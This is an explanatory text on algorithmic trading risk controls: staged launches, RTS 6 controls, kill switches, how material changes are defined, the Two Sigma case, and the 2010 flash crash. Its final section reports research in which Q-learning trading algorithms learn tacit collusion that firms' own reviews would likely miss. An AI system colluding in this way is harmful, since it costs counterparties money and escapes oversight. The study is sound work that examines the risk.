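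## How do firms limit the damage a new release can do?

Some faults survive every check, so firms also limit how much a new release can lose while they learn how it behaves. They plan the installation, start small, raise the limits in steps and keep some limits permanently. FIA's *Guide to the Development and Operation of Automated Trading Systems* (2015) publicly describes these practices in detail. FIA says more than 40 people, including staff of exchanges and brokers, worked on it. Because the industry wrote it, the guide is better evidence of what firms consider good practice than of how many accidents the practice prevents.

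### Between sign-off and the first order

At many larger firms, a signed-off release goes to a change-management board, a regular meeting where people from trading, technology and risk review the changes planned for the coming days. The board mainly looks for clashes. For example, the broker might want to install a new version of the slicing program on the evening when another team is replacing the market data feed. If sales went badly the next morning, staff wouldn't know which change to blame, so the board moves one of them to the following week. A small firm can check for clashes in a short release meeting.

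The board also chooses a deployment window, the period for installing the program, usually while the market is closed. FIA advises firms to consider scheduled economic news as well as market hours. A program installed the night before an interest rate decision would first trade on one of the least typical days of the month.

Article 11 of RTS 6 requires the firm to tell the traders in charge, compliance and risk management about any change in what its systems do. FIA recommends also telling support staff, and telling them again when the installation is finished or abandoned. A trader who doesn't know about the new version may mistake its odd behaviour for a change in the market.

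During the window, technicians copy the release to the live servers. FIA wants each version to have its own identifier, and the firm can then run the fingerprint check that would have caught Knight's eighth server. If the firm installs the release on a few servers at a time, some should still be running the old version, so the check has to compare each server with the version planned for it. Comparing the servers with one another would raise false alarms. The fingerprint should cover settings too, since firms often change these separately from the code. If changing settings while a system runs could have unintended effects, FIA suggests switching it off first.

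Urgent fixes can't wait for the board's next meeting. FIA accepts that they may skip the normal steps, provided that everyone understands how and when to bypass them. The broker might let an emergency fix skip the board's review but never the fingerprint check, which takes seconds and is most useful when people are hurrying.

### Launch limits and the conditions for raising them

Article 8 of RTS 6 requires a firm to set four kinds of limit before it launches an algorithm:

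- the number of financial instruments it trades
- the price, value and number of its orders
- the positions its strategy may hold
- the number of venues to which it sends orders

The article gives no figures and doesn't state when a firm may raise the limits. In a recital, the European Commission asks for "cautious" limits and closer monitoring, even for an algorithm that has already worked well on another venue. Many of the firms in the FCA's 2025 review checked a long-established algorithm as thoroughly as a new one when they took it to a new market. The slicing program, for example, might depend on confirmations arriving within a second, and a slower exchange would break that assumption.

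The broker's plan for the slicing program might look like this:

| Limit | First week | Next two weeks | Following month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 1 | 30 | 100 |
| Largest order | 200 shares, £1,000 | 200 shares, £1,000 | 600 shares, £3,000 |
| Distance from the market price | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Orders a day | 10 | 300 | 10,000 |
| Sales in one company a day | 2,000 shares | 2,000 shares | 20,000 shares |
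| Exchanges | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If the program sold its whole daily allowance at the worst permitted price in the first week, the fund would lose about £100 a day.

The broker should write down the conditions for each step before the launch, when nobody has promising results to defend. To leave the first stage, for example, the program might have to complete 50 orders that all match the specification. Its count of shares sold would have to agree with the exchange's records every evening, and staff would have to explain every rejected order. FIA wants both support staff and trading staff to confirm that the software works as designed. If the plan requires only "stable" behaviour, the desk that wants higher limits will probably decide what "stable" means.

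The last step in this plan raises every limit at once. That saves time, but if the program's costs then rise, staff won't know whether the larger orders or the second exchange caused it. A more cautious broker would add the exchange separately.

When a pilot places only ten orders a day, staff can examine every trade closely, as staff in the FCA's review did. At 10,000 orders a day, they have to rely on software to pick out the orders worth reading, so people check only the early trades one by one.

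### What a clean pilot proves

Suppose each order has the same chance *p* of going wrong, whatever happened to the others. The chance that *n* orders all go right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If that chance is below 5% for some value of *p*, a clean run is good evidence that the true failure rate is lower. The boundary is where:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean orders, the broker can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. That is weak assurance for a program that sends a million orders a day, because a failure rate just under 1% would mean nearly 10,000 bad orders daily.

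A fault that affects one order in 100,000 has a 0.3% chance of appearing in a pilot of 300 orders. At a million orders a day, it would appear about ten times a day. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, a broker would need a pilot of 300,000 orders, which would take about four years at 300 a day.

Even these figures overstate the pilot's chance of finding the fault, because orders sent on the same morning are not independent. The uncapped catch-up rule goes wrong only after a trading halt, so the number of days the pilot runs matters more than the number of orders it sends. Suppose the exchange halts trading in the company's shares on one day in 200. If the program sends 300 orders at one a minute, the pilot ends after five hours and has at most a 0.5% chance of meeting a halt. If it sends ten orders a day, spread across the whole day, for 30 days, the chance rises to about 14%. The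 fault would also do less damage in the slower pilot. After a two-hour halt, the program might send an order for about 600 shares instead of 200, which a watchful trader could notice.

Running the program in 30 companies for one day would be quicker and about as likely to encounter a halt, as long as halts at different companies are independent. But it would expose 30 companies to the program instead of one. Throughout a staged launch, tighter limits reduce both the harm and the evidence. The broker can ease this tradeoff by adding companies while keeping each order tiny, as in the second stage of the plan.

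More small trades would still not show what a full-sized sale does to the price. Under the square-root law, selling the fund's 100,000 shares moves the price by about 20 basis points, and a pilot sale of 2,000 moves it by about 2.8. If impact instead grew in proportion to size, the same pilot result would imply a move 50 times as large for the full sale, or 140 basis points. The pilot can't show which is right, and it can barely measure the 2.8, because the share's price typically drifts by about 14 basis points in ten minutes. The broker has to learn the cost of large sales by making larger ones, which is a good reason to raise the size limit gradually.

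### When rollback is unsafe

If a release goes wrong, FIA suggests that the firm either roll the live systems back to their last stable state or switch off the part of the release that it can't verify. Rolling back is attractive because the old version has a long record, but that record covers only the conditions that version ran in. IF4IT's *Rollback and Remediation Planning*, a general guide to managing software releases, treats rollback as safe only if a fast, well-tested procedure for it already exists.

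Restoring the old version can be dangerous when an order is only partly filled. Suppose the new slicing program has sold 60,000 of the fund's 100,000 shares and recorded this as 600 lots of 100. The old version counts in single shares, so if staff bring it back, it will treat the 600 as shares, calculate that 99,400 remain and start selling them. The fund would end the day having sold 159,400 shares, 59,400 more than it owned. The new version may also have left orders at the exchange that the old one has no record of.

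Going back to the old version can also fail if the firm wrote the new release because of an outside change. If an exchange adopted a new message format over the weekend, the old version can't read Monday's confirmations. Other systems inside the firm may have changed too, as at Knight, where incoming orders still carried the flag that started the abandoned code.

A safer sequence is to stop new orders, cancel the open ones, check the position against the venue's records and only then restore the old version. The broker can rehearse this before launch by letting the new version sell half of an order in the test environment, rolling back and checking that the old version sells only the remaining half. If the rehearsal fails, the firm knows that it will have to stop the program and repair it if the new version fails after launch. A repair made under pressure is also a new release that has had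 little testing.

FIA recommends a review after any such failure, covering what went to plan as well as what didn't.

### Pre-trade controls that stay on

A firm can relax its launch limits, but Article 15 of RTS 6 requires five pre-trade controls for as long as an algorithm trades. These are the controls, with a fault that each could stop:

| Control | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | Blocks orders outside a set price range, one by one and over a period | A sale at 5p by a program that mistakes pounds for pence |
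| Maximum order value | Blocks orders worth too much | The 24,000-share order after the halt, worth £120,000, if the limit is £50,000 |
| Maximum order volume | Blocks orders for too many shares or contracts | The same order, if the limit is 10,000 shares |
| Maximum messages | Stops a program from sending, changing or cancelling orders too often | A loop that cancels and resends one order thousands of times a second |
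| Repeated execution throttle | Disables a strategy after a set number of executions until a designated person turns it back on | A program that restarts the same sale each time it finishes |

A limit on volume does not replace a limit on value, because a limit of 10,000 shares allows an order worth £50,000 in a £5 share and one worth £5 million in a £500 share.

The firm must also set market and credit risk limits and block orders that risk breaching them. It may send an order that a control has blocked only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. Risk management must verify the exception and a designated person must authorise it, so this is one of the few cases where RTS 6 requires a person to approve a single order.

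In 2024, two years after a flash crash (a sudden plunge in prices) in the Nordic markets, ESMA and national supervisors examined how firms used these controls. Most firms had built them into their trading, but practices differed and were not always robust. ESMA now expects a firm to apply its limits on value and volume to both the parent order and each child order, and to check the running total of the child orders against the parent. That check is meant to catch loops like the one in Knight's router, where each order could look normal on its own.

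Limits are hard to set at the right level. A loose limit will let bad orders pass, but if a limit blocks good orders every morning, staff will get used to routinely approving exceptions. ESMA asks firms to justify their levels with quantitative data, count how often each control triggers, and test the controls before use and after events that cast doubt on them.

Where a firm puts its controls also matters. ESMA suggests writing the strictest limits into the algorithm's own code where possible, but if those are the firm's only limits, a faulty release could disable them. Many firms in the FCA's review instead ran their controls on an internal server, which stopped any order that breached one from leaving the firm. Using both is better because the server's limits don't depend on the new code.

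The FCA judged that all ten of those specialist firms had adequate pre-trade controls, though some had not made clear who was responsible for them. In November 2026, however, the FCA told wholesale banks to strengthen their algorithmic trading controls after failures led to unintended positions, according to Jakubowski's *FCA warns banks over trading controls and T+1 settlement risks* (2026), an article in the trade publication FOW.

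Some faults pass all five controls. The program with the reversed sign bought two futures contracts a minute, at normal prices and in tiny orders. FIA's *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024) describes a limit that suits this fault, a maximum position during the day. If the fund started with 1,000 contracts and the limit was 1,200, the program would have to stop after 100 minutes. FIA wants the calculation to include open orders as well as completed trades, since the open orders might all be filled. It calls the limit a "speed bump", partly because a firm that trades through several systems may not know its total position at any moment.

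### What a kill switch can and can't undo

Article 12 of RTS 6 requires a firm to be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all venues. FIA's definition of a kill switch also includes stopping new orders. European firms need that ability too, because Article 14 requires them to be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorder. Article 14 also requires a policy on using the kill switch and arrangements for managing the orders and positions left behind.

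Those positions are the main difficulty. If someone stops the reversed program after 100 minutes, the fund still holds 200 contracts it never wanted, and a person has to sell them. A program that buys one share and sells another to balance the risk is more awkward to stop, because a stop between the two trades leaves the risk unbalanced. FIA therefore allows for a switch that blocks orders that would add to risk and lets through those that would reduce it. The switch needs a correct record of the position, which the firm may not have if the fault is in how the program counts its trades.

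People also take time to press a kill switch. RTS 6 requires alerts within five seconds, but Infinium's oil algorithm sent all 6,767 of its orders in about three. Pressing the switch after that could have cancelled only the orders that had not yet traded.

FIA calls the kill switch a last resort and suggests that it may ultimately be redundant where traders, brokers and exchanges all have adequate pre-trade controls. Infinium's case supports treating the switch as a last resort, since a working limit would have acted sooner than any person. But the switch is still useful alongside such controls, because people set limits with particular faults in mind, and a firm may notice strange behaviour that no limit covers. Keeping the switch has little downside, provided that staff know when to use it.

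FIA recommends that both the trader and the person responsible for risk be able to operate a firm's own kill switch. If a broker stops a client's program through a kill switch at the exchange, the client should not be able to restart the program. Exchanges should register the people who may use their switches and warn them of the consequences beforehand.

Many exchanges also offer cancel-on-disconnect, which cancels a firm's open orders if its connection fails. After a major network failure at the firm, this may be the only automatic way to cancel its orders. FIA wants it to be optional because cancelling can add risk. A firm that has bought shares and is waiting to sell them through an open order would lose that order along with its connection and be unable to send another.

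## Which changes need a new approval?

Trading programs change often because developers correct faults, traders ask for new settings, and exchanges alter their own systems. Retesting and reauthorising the slicing program after every tiny change would delay useful corrections, but if the broker never did so, the program in the market would soon differ from the approved version. RTS 6 therefore attaches most of its duties to changes that are "substantial" or "material", though it defines neither word.

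### What RTS 6 requires after a change

The European Commission used slightly different words for different duties:

| Article | Trigger | What the firm must do |
|---|---|---|
| 5(2) | A "substantial update" of an algorithm, system or strategy | Have a designated person authorise it |
| 5(5) | "Substantial changes" to the trading system or its access to a venue | Test further |
| 5(7) | Any "material change" to the software | Record when someone made it, who made it, who approved it and what it changed |
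| 6 | A "material update" | Run a new conformance test |
| 11(1) | A proposed "material change" to the production environment | Have a designated person review it first |
| 11(2) | Any change in what the systems do | Tell the traders in charge, compliance and risk management |

Read literally, this wording would let the broker call a change material but not substantial, and so record it without getting it authorised under Article 5(2). ESMA's 2026 briefing defines the two terms identically, so supervisors who follow it would not accept that distinction.

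The records under Article 5(7) help a firm trace the cause of an accident. If the slicing program sells too fast on Thursday, the broker can look up who halved the interval on Wednesday evening and who approved it. But the article doesn't require a firm to record changes it judged immaterial, or its reasons for that judgement. A supervisor who suspects that a firm treats too few changes as material has to look for unrecorded changes elsewhere, such as in the code repository. Settings in a separate database may not appear there, and a firm could argue that they aren't "software".

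Article 11 of the European Commission's rules extends the duty of review to the whole production environment, so moving the slicing program to faster servers could need a review even if nobody edits the code. The depth of the review must be in proportion to the size of the change. An hour might be enough for the server move, while a new risk system might take weeks.

The FCA's latest proposals for the UK version would only remove short-selling details from its record-keeping rules, according to the National Law Review's *FCA Consults on Guidance and Transitional Provisions*. The words would therefore stay undefined in the UK too.

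### ESMA's six kinds of change

ESMA, which counts a change as material if it may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance, lists six kinds of change after which it would be good practice to consider testing again. In the slicing program, each kind includes changes that are clearly material and others that people could argue about:

| Kind of change | Clearly material | Open to dispute |
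|---|---|---|
| Logic | Adding unsold shares to the next order | Rewriting the same calculation to run faster |
| Execution | Using orders that trade at once instead of orders that wait in the book | Sending each order a few seconds early or late, at random |
| Scope | Selling Japanese shares as well as British ones | Adding one more British company to a hundred similar ones |
| Risk controls | Raising the cap on each order from 600 shares to 6,000 | Lowering the cap from 600 shares to 500 |
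| Outside dependencies | Replacing the market data supplier | The existing supplier updates its own software |
| Learning components | Retraining a neural network with new kinds of input | Refitting one weight every month by the same method |

The words "may alter" make the definition very broad. To show that the faster calculation is an immaterial change, developers could run both versions on a year of recorded data and compare every order. A perfect match would be good evidence, although the faster version could still behave differently in a situation the data did not include.

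Lowering a cap reduces the size of any single mistake, but the program might then fail to finish a sale by the end of the day. On a volatile morning, a risk manager may want the lower cap immediately. Article 11 requires a review before any material change, but a two-minute check by a designated person could be thorough enough for a tighter limit. Loosening a limit deserves much more scrutiny. ESMA wants risk and compliance staff to take part in any change to a hard limit (one that traders can't override).

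The data supplier's update is the hardest change to handle, because the broker may not know about it. A contract can require the supplier to give notice so the broker can decide whether to test.

### Where one strategy ends and another begins

Whether a change looks material also depends on how the firm defines an algorithm. In 2021 the Dutch supervisor, the AFM, reported that some trading firms treated each algorithm as a complete strategy. Others used the same algorithm in several strategies, or counted a combination of algorithms as one strategy. The AFM encouraged firms to choose a definition and use it consistently from development to deployment.

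A firm can avoid reviews by defining its strategies either broadly or narrowly. If a broker treats all its order-splitting programs, in every country, as one strategy, adding Japan looks like a small extension of something it has already approved. If it instead treats the program as a separate strategy for each client, raising the selling rate from 200 shares a minute to 250 adds only 50 shares to each strategy, or 1% of the 5,000 traded each minute. But if ten clients are selling the same company's shares, the change adds 500 shares a minute, or 10%.

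ESMA now defines a strategy as a set of decision logic, carried out by one or more algorithms, that autonomously pursues a defined trading objective. A strategy must produce observable trading behaviour and be testable and distinguishable from others. These conditions make it harder to defend counting ten clients' copies of the slicing program as ten strategies, because the copies behave identically. They do less to prevent a firm from grouping many programs into one strategy. ESMA's example of an objective, "execution optimisation", could describe every order-splitting program the broker owns. An objective may also be specific to certain instruments or venues, so firms can still choose how broadly to define a strategy.

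The broker could avoid much of the argument by tracing each change through the code. For every edited file, its software can list all the programs and markets that use the file, whatever the firm calls them. Such a list could have helped Latour when its affiliate's staff changed code that the two firms shared.

The Dutch supervisor, the AFM, has made these definitions a priority. In *Expectations for the use of algorithmic trading further clarified* (2026), it says it expects firms to apply a consistent definition of an algorithm and of a material change. It also planned to request validation reports from some firms and banks in the third quarter of 2026.

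### How small changes add up

Many firms recalibrate their programs regularly, which means refitting the settings to recent data. ESMA warns that a series of small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested.

Suppose the broker treats a change as material only if it moves a setting by more than 2%, and a monthly recalibration raises one setting by 1.9% each time. After twelve months the setting has grown by a factor of:

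1.019¹² ≈ 1.25

It has risen by 25% without a single review. After just over three years it will have doubled.

In the program that predicts its own impact, the setting might be the 10 in 10 × √*p*, the predicted impact in basis points when the program trades *p*% of the volume. With a target of 20 basis points, the program at first sells 4% of the volume, or 200 shares a minute, and finishes the fund's sale in 500 minutes. After a year of small increases, the setting is about 12.5. The program now sells about 2.5% of the volume, or 127 shares a minute, and the fund still has about 35,000 shares left to sell when the London market closes after 510 minutes.

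The recalibrations may all have been correct. If selling has become more expensive, the program should slow down, but the fund might prefer to pay more and finish the sale. Someone has to ask which it prefers, and under the 2% rule nobody does. Random errors would tend to cancel out over a year, so twelve rises in a row suggest either that the market has changed or that something is wrong with the data.

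There are several ways to catch the drift:

| Remedy | When the monthly rises would lead to a review | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Add up the changes to each setting since the last approval, and review when they pass 2% | In the second month | Misses small changes to several settings at once |
| Run the last approved version and the new one on the same data, and review if their orders differ by more than 2% | In the first month, because the program already sells 3.7% more slowly | The data may omit unusual situations |
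| Approve a range for the setting, such as 9 to 11 | In the sixth month | Becomes hard to test when many settings have ranges |
| Approve every change | Every month | The approver may see only a 1.9% rise each time |

Adding up the changes takes little work, but the broker also has to consider the combined effect of changing different settings. If it lowers the 10 in the formula by 1.9% and raises the 20-point target by 1.9%, the program sells about 8% faster, although neither setting has changed by 2%.

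Comparing the orders would catch this, and it comes closest to ESMA's definition because it measures behaviour. The broker must compare each new version with the last one a person approved, because drift can escape notice again if the comparison is with the previous month's version. The broker also has to keep the approved version in working order, and the recorded data should include trading halts.

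An approved range works well for settings that the firm expects to change often. Before approving a range of 9 to 11, the approver would want tests at both ends, where the program sells about 247 and 165 shares a minute. Testing both ends is manageable for one setting, but ten settings have 1,024 combinations of highest and lowest values, and the program may behave worst at values in between.

Approving a range may be the only practical choice for settings that change during the day. ESMA considers it good practice, where feasible, for firms to measure the market impact of their orders during trading and update their pre-trade controls accordingly. Nobody can approve each new limit at that pace, so the firm has to approve the rule for updating the limits and how far they may move.

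Approving every change avoids arguments about which changes are material, but small changes can still add up unnoticed unless the approver also sees the total change since the last full review. At ten minutes each, 200 changes a week would also take 33 hours to approve, and an approver with that workload may stop reading closely.

### What the FCA found firms doing

Most of the ten firms in the FCA's 2025 review had documented a clear definition of a material change and had formal processes for applying it consistently, but others had not clearly documented a definition. Many firms gave relevant staff continuous training on the policy. Some required a senior manager to approve every change, material or not. The FCA did not publish any of the definitions, so they may have been much narrower than the one ESMA issued six months later.

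Some firms also checked for false negatives, changes that staff had wrongly classed as immaterial. The FCA did not describe their methods. The broker could do it by having someone outside the trading desk reclassify a random sample of the changes classed as immaterial every three months. If staff had classed 2,000 changes as immaterial and the checker disagreed about 3 of the 50 sampled, the broker would estimate that it had missed about 120 material changes. The sample is small, so the true number could be anywhere from about 25 to 330, but even the lower figure would justify reviewing the definition. This check is one of the most useful practices in the review because it gives evidence of whether the firm's classification works.

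### Two Sigma's altered models

All these methods depend on the firm knowing that something has changed. At the American investment manager Two Sigma, an employee allegedly changed models for nearly two years without telling anyone.

In *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025), the SEC alleges that Jian Wu, who built models that forecast how securities would perform, secretly altered at least fourteen models he had created or helped create between November 2021 and August 2023. It alleges that he told Two Sigma the models produced unique forecasts, although his changes made them effectively copy the forecasts of the firm's other models.

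Copying matters because firms trust a forecast more when independent models agree. Suppose two models both predict that a share will beat the market by 1%, each with a typical error of 4%. If their errors are independent, the average of the two forecasts has a typical error of about 2.8%. If one model copies the other, the error is still 4%. A common rule sets the size of a holding by dividing the forecast by the square of its error, so a firm that mistook the copy for an independent forecast would buy twice as many shares as the evidence justified.

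According to the SEC, the changes caused Two Sigma to trade in amounts, concentrations and frequencies that it had not intended. They caused at least $165 million of harm to certain clients, which Two Sigma repaid, while Wu received millions of dollars in incentive pay. Prosecutors brought criminal charges on the same day. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Tweaked Models to Boost His Pay, US Says* (2025) reports an accusation that Wu made the models appear to earn higher returns than they did. Prosecutors said he was a fugitive, according to Foley & Lardner's *Parallel SEC-Criminal Actions Have Not Gone Away* (2025), so a court may not test the allegations soon.

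Two Sigma had already settled with the SEC in January 2025 over its own part, paying a $90 million penalty. The SEC found in its order that employees had recognised weaknesses in the firm's models by March 2019, more than two years before the alleged changes began. The firm did not address the weaknesses until August 2023.

The firm needs to make unapproved changes impossible, for example by letting live models read their settings only from a store that no employee can edit alone. A better definition of material change would not have helped, because an employee who hides a change doesn't ask whether it is material. Comparing each model's forecasts with those of its last approved version would give the firm a second chance to catch a hidden change, since the forecasts of a model that was supposed to be unique would start to move in step with another model's.

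### Models that retrain themselves

Retraining can change a program's behaviour without anyone editing its settings. The AFM's *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms* describes a 2022 study of Dutch high-frequency firms. Their models mainly predicted a price from activity in the order book, and other code used the prediction to decide what to trade. The AFM found no reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which action to take, though some firms expected to use it soon. In a 2023 speech, the AFM said the research showed that between 80% and 100% of trading algorithms used some form of machine learning. The study covered only a sample of firms, and the AFM did not claim that it represented high-frequency trading as a whole.

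Suppose the broker's neural network retrains itself after the market closes each day:

```
weights tomorrow = train(weights today, today's data)
```

The person who authorises the release can test the first set of weights, but after the first night the program will run on weights that nobody had seen at sign-off. That person is therefore approving the training procedure and any limits around the network.

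RTS 6 doesn't say whether that is enough, and ESMA acknowledges that neither RTS 6 nor MiFID II specifically addresses AI. ESMA lists retraining among the changes after which firms should consider new tests, and says that testing is required after every material change. The broker could still argue that retraining is part of the approved algorithm's normal operation. But if each night's retraining may alter the program's behaviour, a strict reading would require about 250 rounds of testing and authorisation a year.

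The broker's software could test the new weights each night on a fixed set of past days, including some with trading halts, and compare the orders with those of the last version that a person approved. If the orders differed by more than an agreed amount, the software would keep the old weights until someone had looked at the difference. Comparing with the previous night's version instead would let small changes build up, since 250 nightly rises of 1.9% would multiply a quantity by more than a hundred.

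The program could drift in one direction because its own trading affects the data it learns from. If the network sells faster, the price falls further during its sales. In the next night's data, prices tend to fall while it is selling, so it may learn to sell even faster to finish before the fall.

A person should review the network at fixed intervals, even if it has passed every nightly test. American bank guidance leaves the interval to the bank. Monthly reviews would be a reasonable start, with more frequent ones if the network often came close to the agreed limit.

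The AFM expects firms to be able to explain why they sent their orders. If a network changes nightly, the broker must at least know which weights produced each order. A million weights take up about four megabytes, so a year of nightly versions would fit in about one gigabyte. With those weights and the logged inputs, the broker can reproduce an order and test how it would have changed if the price had been a penny higher. This test shows what the network responded to, but not whether the response made sense.

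## What does testing one algorithm miss about many?

A firm tests its own program, but in live trading that program's orders move prices, and other firms' programs respond to those prices. Several programs can each pass their own tests and still cause a crash together.

Suppose an algorithm sells whenever the price falls, and its sales push the price down by a further 0.3 of the fall it responded to. Bad news takes 1p off a share. The algorithm's sales take off another 0.3p, its response to that takes off 0.09p, and so on:

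1 + 0.3 + 0.09 + … = 1/(1 − 0.3) ≈ 1.43

If *n* firms each run such an algorithm, every one of them responds to the falls that the others cause, and the total becomes 1/(1 − 0.3*n*):

| Algorithms running | Total fall after a first fall of 1p |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.43p |
| 2 | 2.5p |
| 3 | 10p |
| 4 | No limit |

With four algorithms, each round of selling moves the price 1.2 times as far as the round before, and after ten rounds the share is down 32p. Nothing in their selling rule would stop the fall, though a real one would end when the algorithms had sold everything, reached their limits or pushed the price low enough to attract buyers.

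If each firm refuses to release any algorithm that would more than double a fall in price, all four algorithms pass, because each one alone turns a 1p fall into a 1.43p fall. Neither a replay nor a small pilot would reveal the problem, because neither shows how full-sized sales affect the price.

The 0.3 also depends on how many buyers there are. If half of them leave, each sale might move the price twice as far. One algorithm would then turn a 1p fall into a 2.5p fall, and two would make the price fall without limit.

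Some programs buy when the price falls. If one of these offsets 0.2 of each fall, three sellers and this buyer produce a total fall of 1/(1 − 0.9 + 0.2), or about 3.3p. If the buyer's risk limit then switches it off to protect its owner, the total fall returns to 10p, three times as large for everyone else.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main American share indices fell by 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as fast. Can Turtles Fly's blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reproduces the summary of the joint report by CFTC and SEC staff. Markets were already nervous about Greece's debts. Orders waiting to buy E-mini futures, which track the S&P 500 index of large American companies, had shrunk since the morning from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion.

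At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company, which officials identified as Waddell & Reed, began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion to protect the shares it held against a further fall. Its program sent orders equal to 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, without regard to price or time, and finished the sale in 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, the company had used human traders and several programs that took account of price, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell.

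High-frequency traders, which trade very often and hold small positions, were probably the first buyers. They built up about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 between 2:41 and 2:44. With too few other buyers, they then traded mostly with one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of the market's volume, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. The fund's program responded to the rising volume by selling faster.

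This loop is the same kind as in the worked model, but it ran through volume instead of price. Suppose fast traders resell each contract *k* times before it reaches a buyer who keeps it. Each contract the program sells then adds 1 + *k* contracts to the market's volume, and a minute later the program sells 0.09 × (1 + *k*) more in response. That is 0.09 of a contract if *k* is 0, but 1.08 if *k* is 11, which makes the program speed up every minute. A tester who replayed an ordinary day would see a steady program taking a modest share of trading, because the recorded volume would not grow in response to the program's sales.

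According to CME's account, published by the SEC, the price dropped 12.75 points, or about 1.2%, in roughly half a second at the end of the fall, as several traders sold 1,100 contracts. The final six points took five thousandths of a second, on stop orders for about 400 contracts. A stop order is an instruction to sell once the price falls to a set level, so one sale can lower the price enough to trigger the next.

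CME then paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Its Stop Logic function pauses trading when a chain of stop orders would move the price outside a preset range, six points for the E-mini. Traders could still enter and cancel orders during the pause, and trading reopened with an auction. Prices steadied and then rose, although the fund's program kept selling for about five more minutes.

A second crisis was starting in individual shares. Many firms that normally stood ready to buy had set their systems to pause after large price moves, so that staff could check for bad data and review their risks. These controls are sensible and supervisors want them, but so many systems paused that some shares had almost no buyers left, and some traded at a penny. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities, all at prices at least 60% away from those a few minutes earlier.

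### Who caused it?

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) examined every E-mini trade on the day of the crash and the three days before it, including the account on each side. They classified 16 of more than 15,000 accounts as high-frequency traders. Together, these 16 accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000 contracts.

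The link between their holdings and the price was also much the same during the fall as on the earlier days. On those days, they made 34% of the sales that used up waiting bids, but 55% of the last 100 such sales before the best bid fell. Selling this way does more damage when few bids are left. A supervisor comparing each program with its usual behaviour might therefore have seen nothing wrong. The finding is limited because the data contain only completed trades and a statistical test can miss a real change.

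In a 2014 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues wrote that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it. The published version makes no causal claim about them.

CME Group (2010) disputed the emphasis on the fund's program. It said the sale was 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume and less than 5% of all sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the decline. It also said that more than half of the sale happened while prices were rising. CME had an interest in defending its market and its customer, but the joint report's figures are consistent with the last point.

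The percentages are less persuasive, because much of the volume came from fast traders reselling the same contracts. The joint report also gives figures for investors who were building or reducing lasting positions. Between 2:32 and 2:45, these investors sold about 30,000 more contracts than they bought. The fund's program sold about 35,000 in that time, more than the group's net sales.

The US government later accused a London trader, Navinder Sarao, of contributing to the crash with large sell orders he never meant to execute. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, studied the full order book to the millisecond and found almost no link between orders waiting far from the market price and later price moves. They concluded that Sarao's orders were highly unlikely to have caused the crash and that the fund's sale, in that day's conditions, was enough to explain it.

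Aldrich and colleagues also questioned whether the five-second pause ended the fall. Reports of trades in a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 had been arriving later and later since the crash began. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the system began labeling the reports as late, and the recovery began at once. Traders may have come back because they could tell which prices were old. Aldrich and colleagues call this idea preliminary, and the pause may still have been necessary.

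CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) wrote in *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit". The worked model illustrates one reason why the argument over blame is so hard to settle. With three algorithms running, removing any one of them cuts the fall from 10p to 2.5p, so each program is a cause. But each owner can truthfully say that their program is almost harmless alone.

### Algorithms that learn to hold back

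Programs can also harm other traders together without any crash. Suppose two traders each know that a share will be worth 10p more than its current price by the end of the day. Every 1,000 shares they buy between them raises the price they pay by 1p:

| What they do | First buys | Second buys | First's profit | Second's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 3,333 | 3,333 | £111 | £111 |
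| Both hold back | 2,500 | 2,500 | £125 | £125 |
| First cheats | 3,750 | 2,500 | £141 | £94 |

Holding back earns both traders more, at the expense of the people who sell to them, and leaves the price 5p below the share's true value instead of 3.3p. But each trader is tempted to cheat, so economists have long asked what could keep such an arrangement going.

One way to deter cheating is a price trigger. If both traders hold back, the price rises by 5p. If one cheats, it rises by 6.25p, and the other can respond by competing for a while. Cheating gains about £16 once, and each later round of competition costs the cheat about £14, so two rounds are enough to make cheating unprofitable.

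In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) tested whether learning algorithms reach this outcome by themselves. In each period of their simulated market, several algorithms receive private information about a new asset's value and trade on it. Other traders place random orders, another group buys when the price is low, and a market maker sets the price. The algorithms can't communicate and don't know who else is trading or how the price is formed.

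Each algorithm keeps a table with a score for every combination of a situation and an amount to trade. The situation consists of the last price, the last asset's value and the current asset's value. The algorithm usually picks the amount with the highest score, but sometimes picks at random, often at first and more rarely later. After each period it updates one score:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit + ρ × best score in the next situation)

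Here α sets how much the latest result counts, and ρ sets how much future profits count. Economists call this method Q-learning.

The algorithms earned more than competing traders would have across a wide range of settings. They did this in two ways, depending on how much random trading there was. When there was little, the last price was a good sign of how much everyone had bought, and the algorithms learned to trade gently after small price moves and aggressively after large ones. This works like a price trigger, although nobody had programmed one.

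With a lot of random trading, the algorithms could no longer tell from the price who had held back, so a trigger could not work. They still traded too gently because of a flaw in how they learned. An algorithm might buy 3,333 shares just as random buyers pushed the price up, make a poor profit and give that amount a low score. It would then rarely choose that amount again, so the score stayed too low. If luck made a score too high, the algorithm would keep choosing that amount and correct the score. Dou and colleagues call the route through triggers "artificial intelligence" and the route through this learning flaw "artificial stupidity".

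A firm's own review probably wouldn't find either one, because the code contains no instruction to collude and sends no messages to rivals, and the program would do well in a test of its profits.

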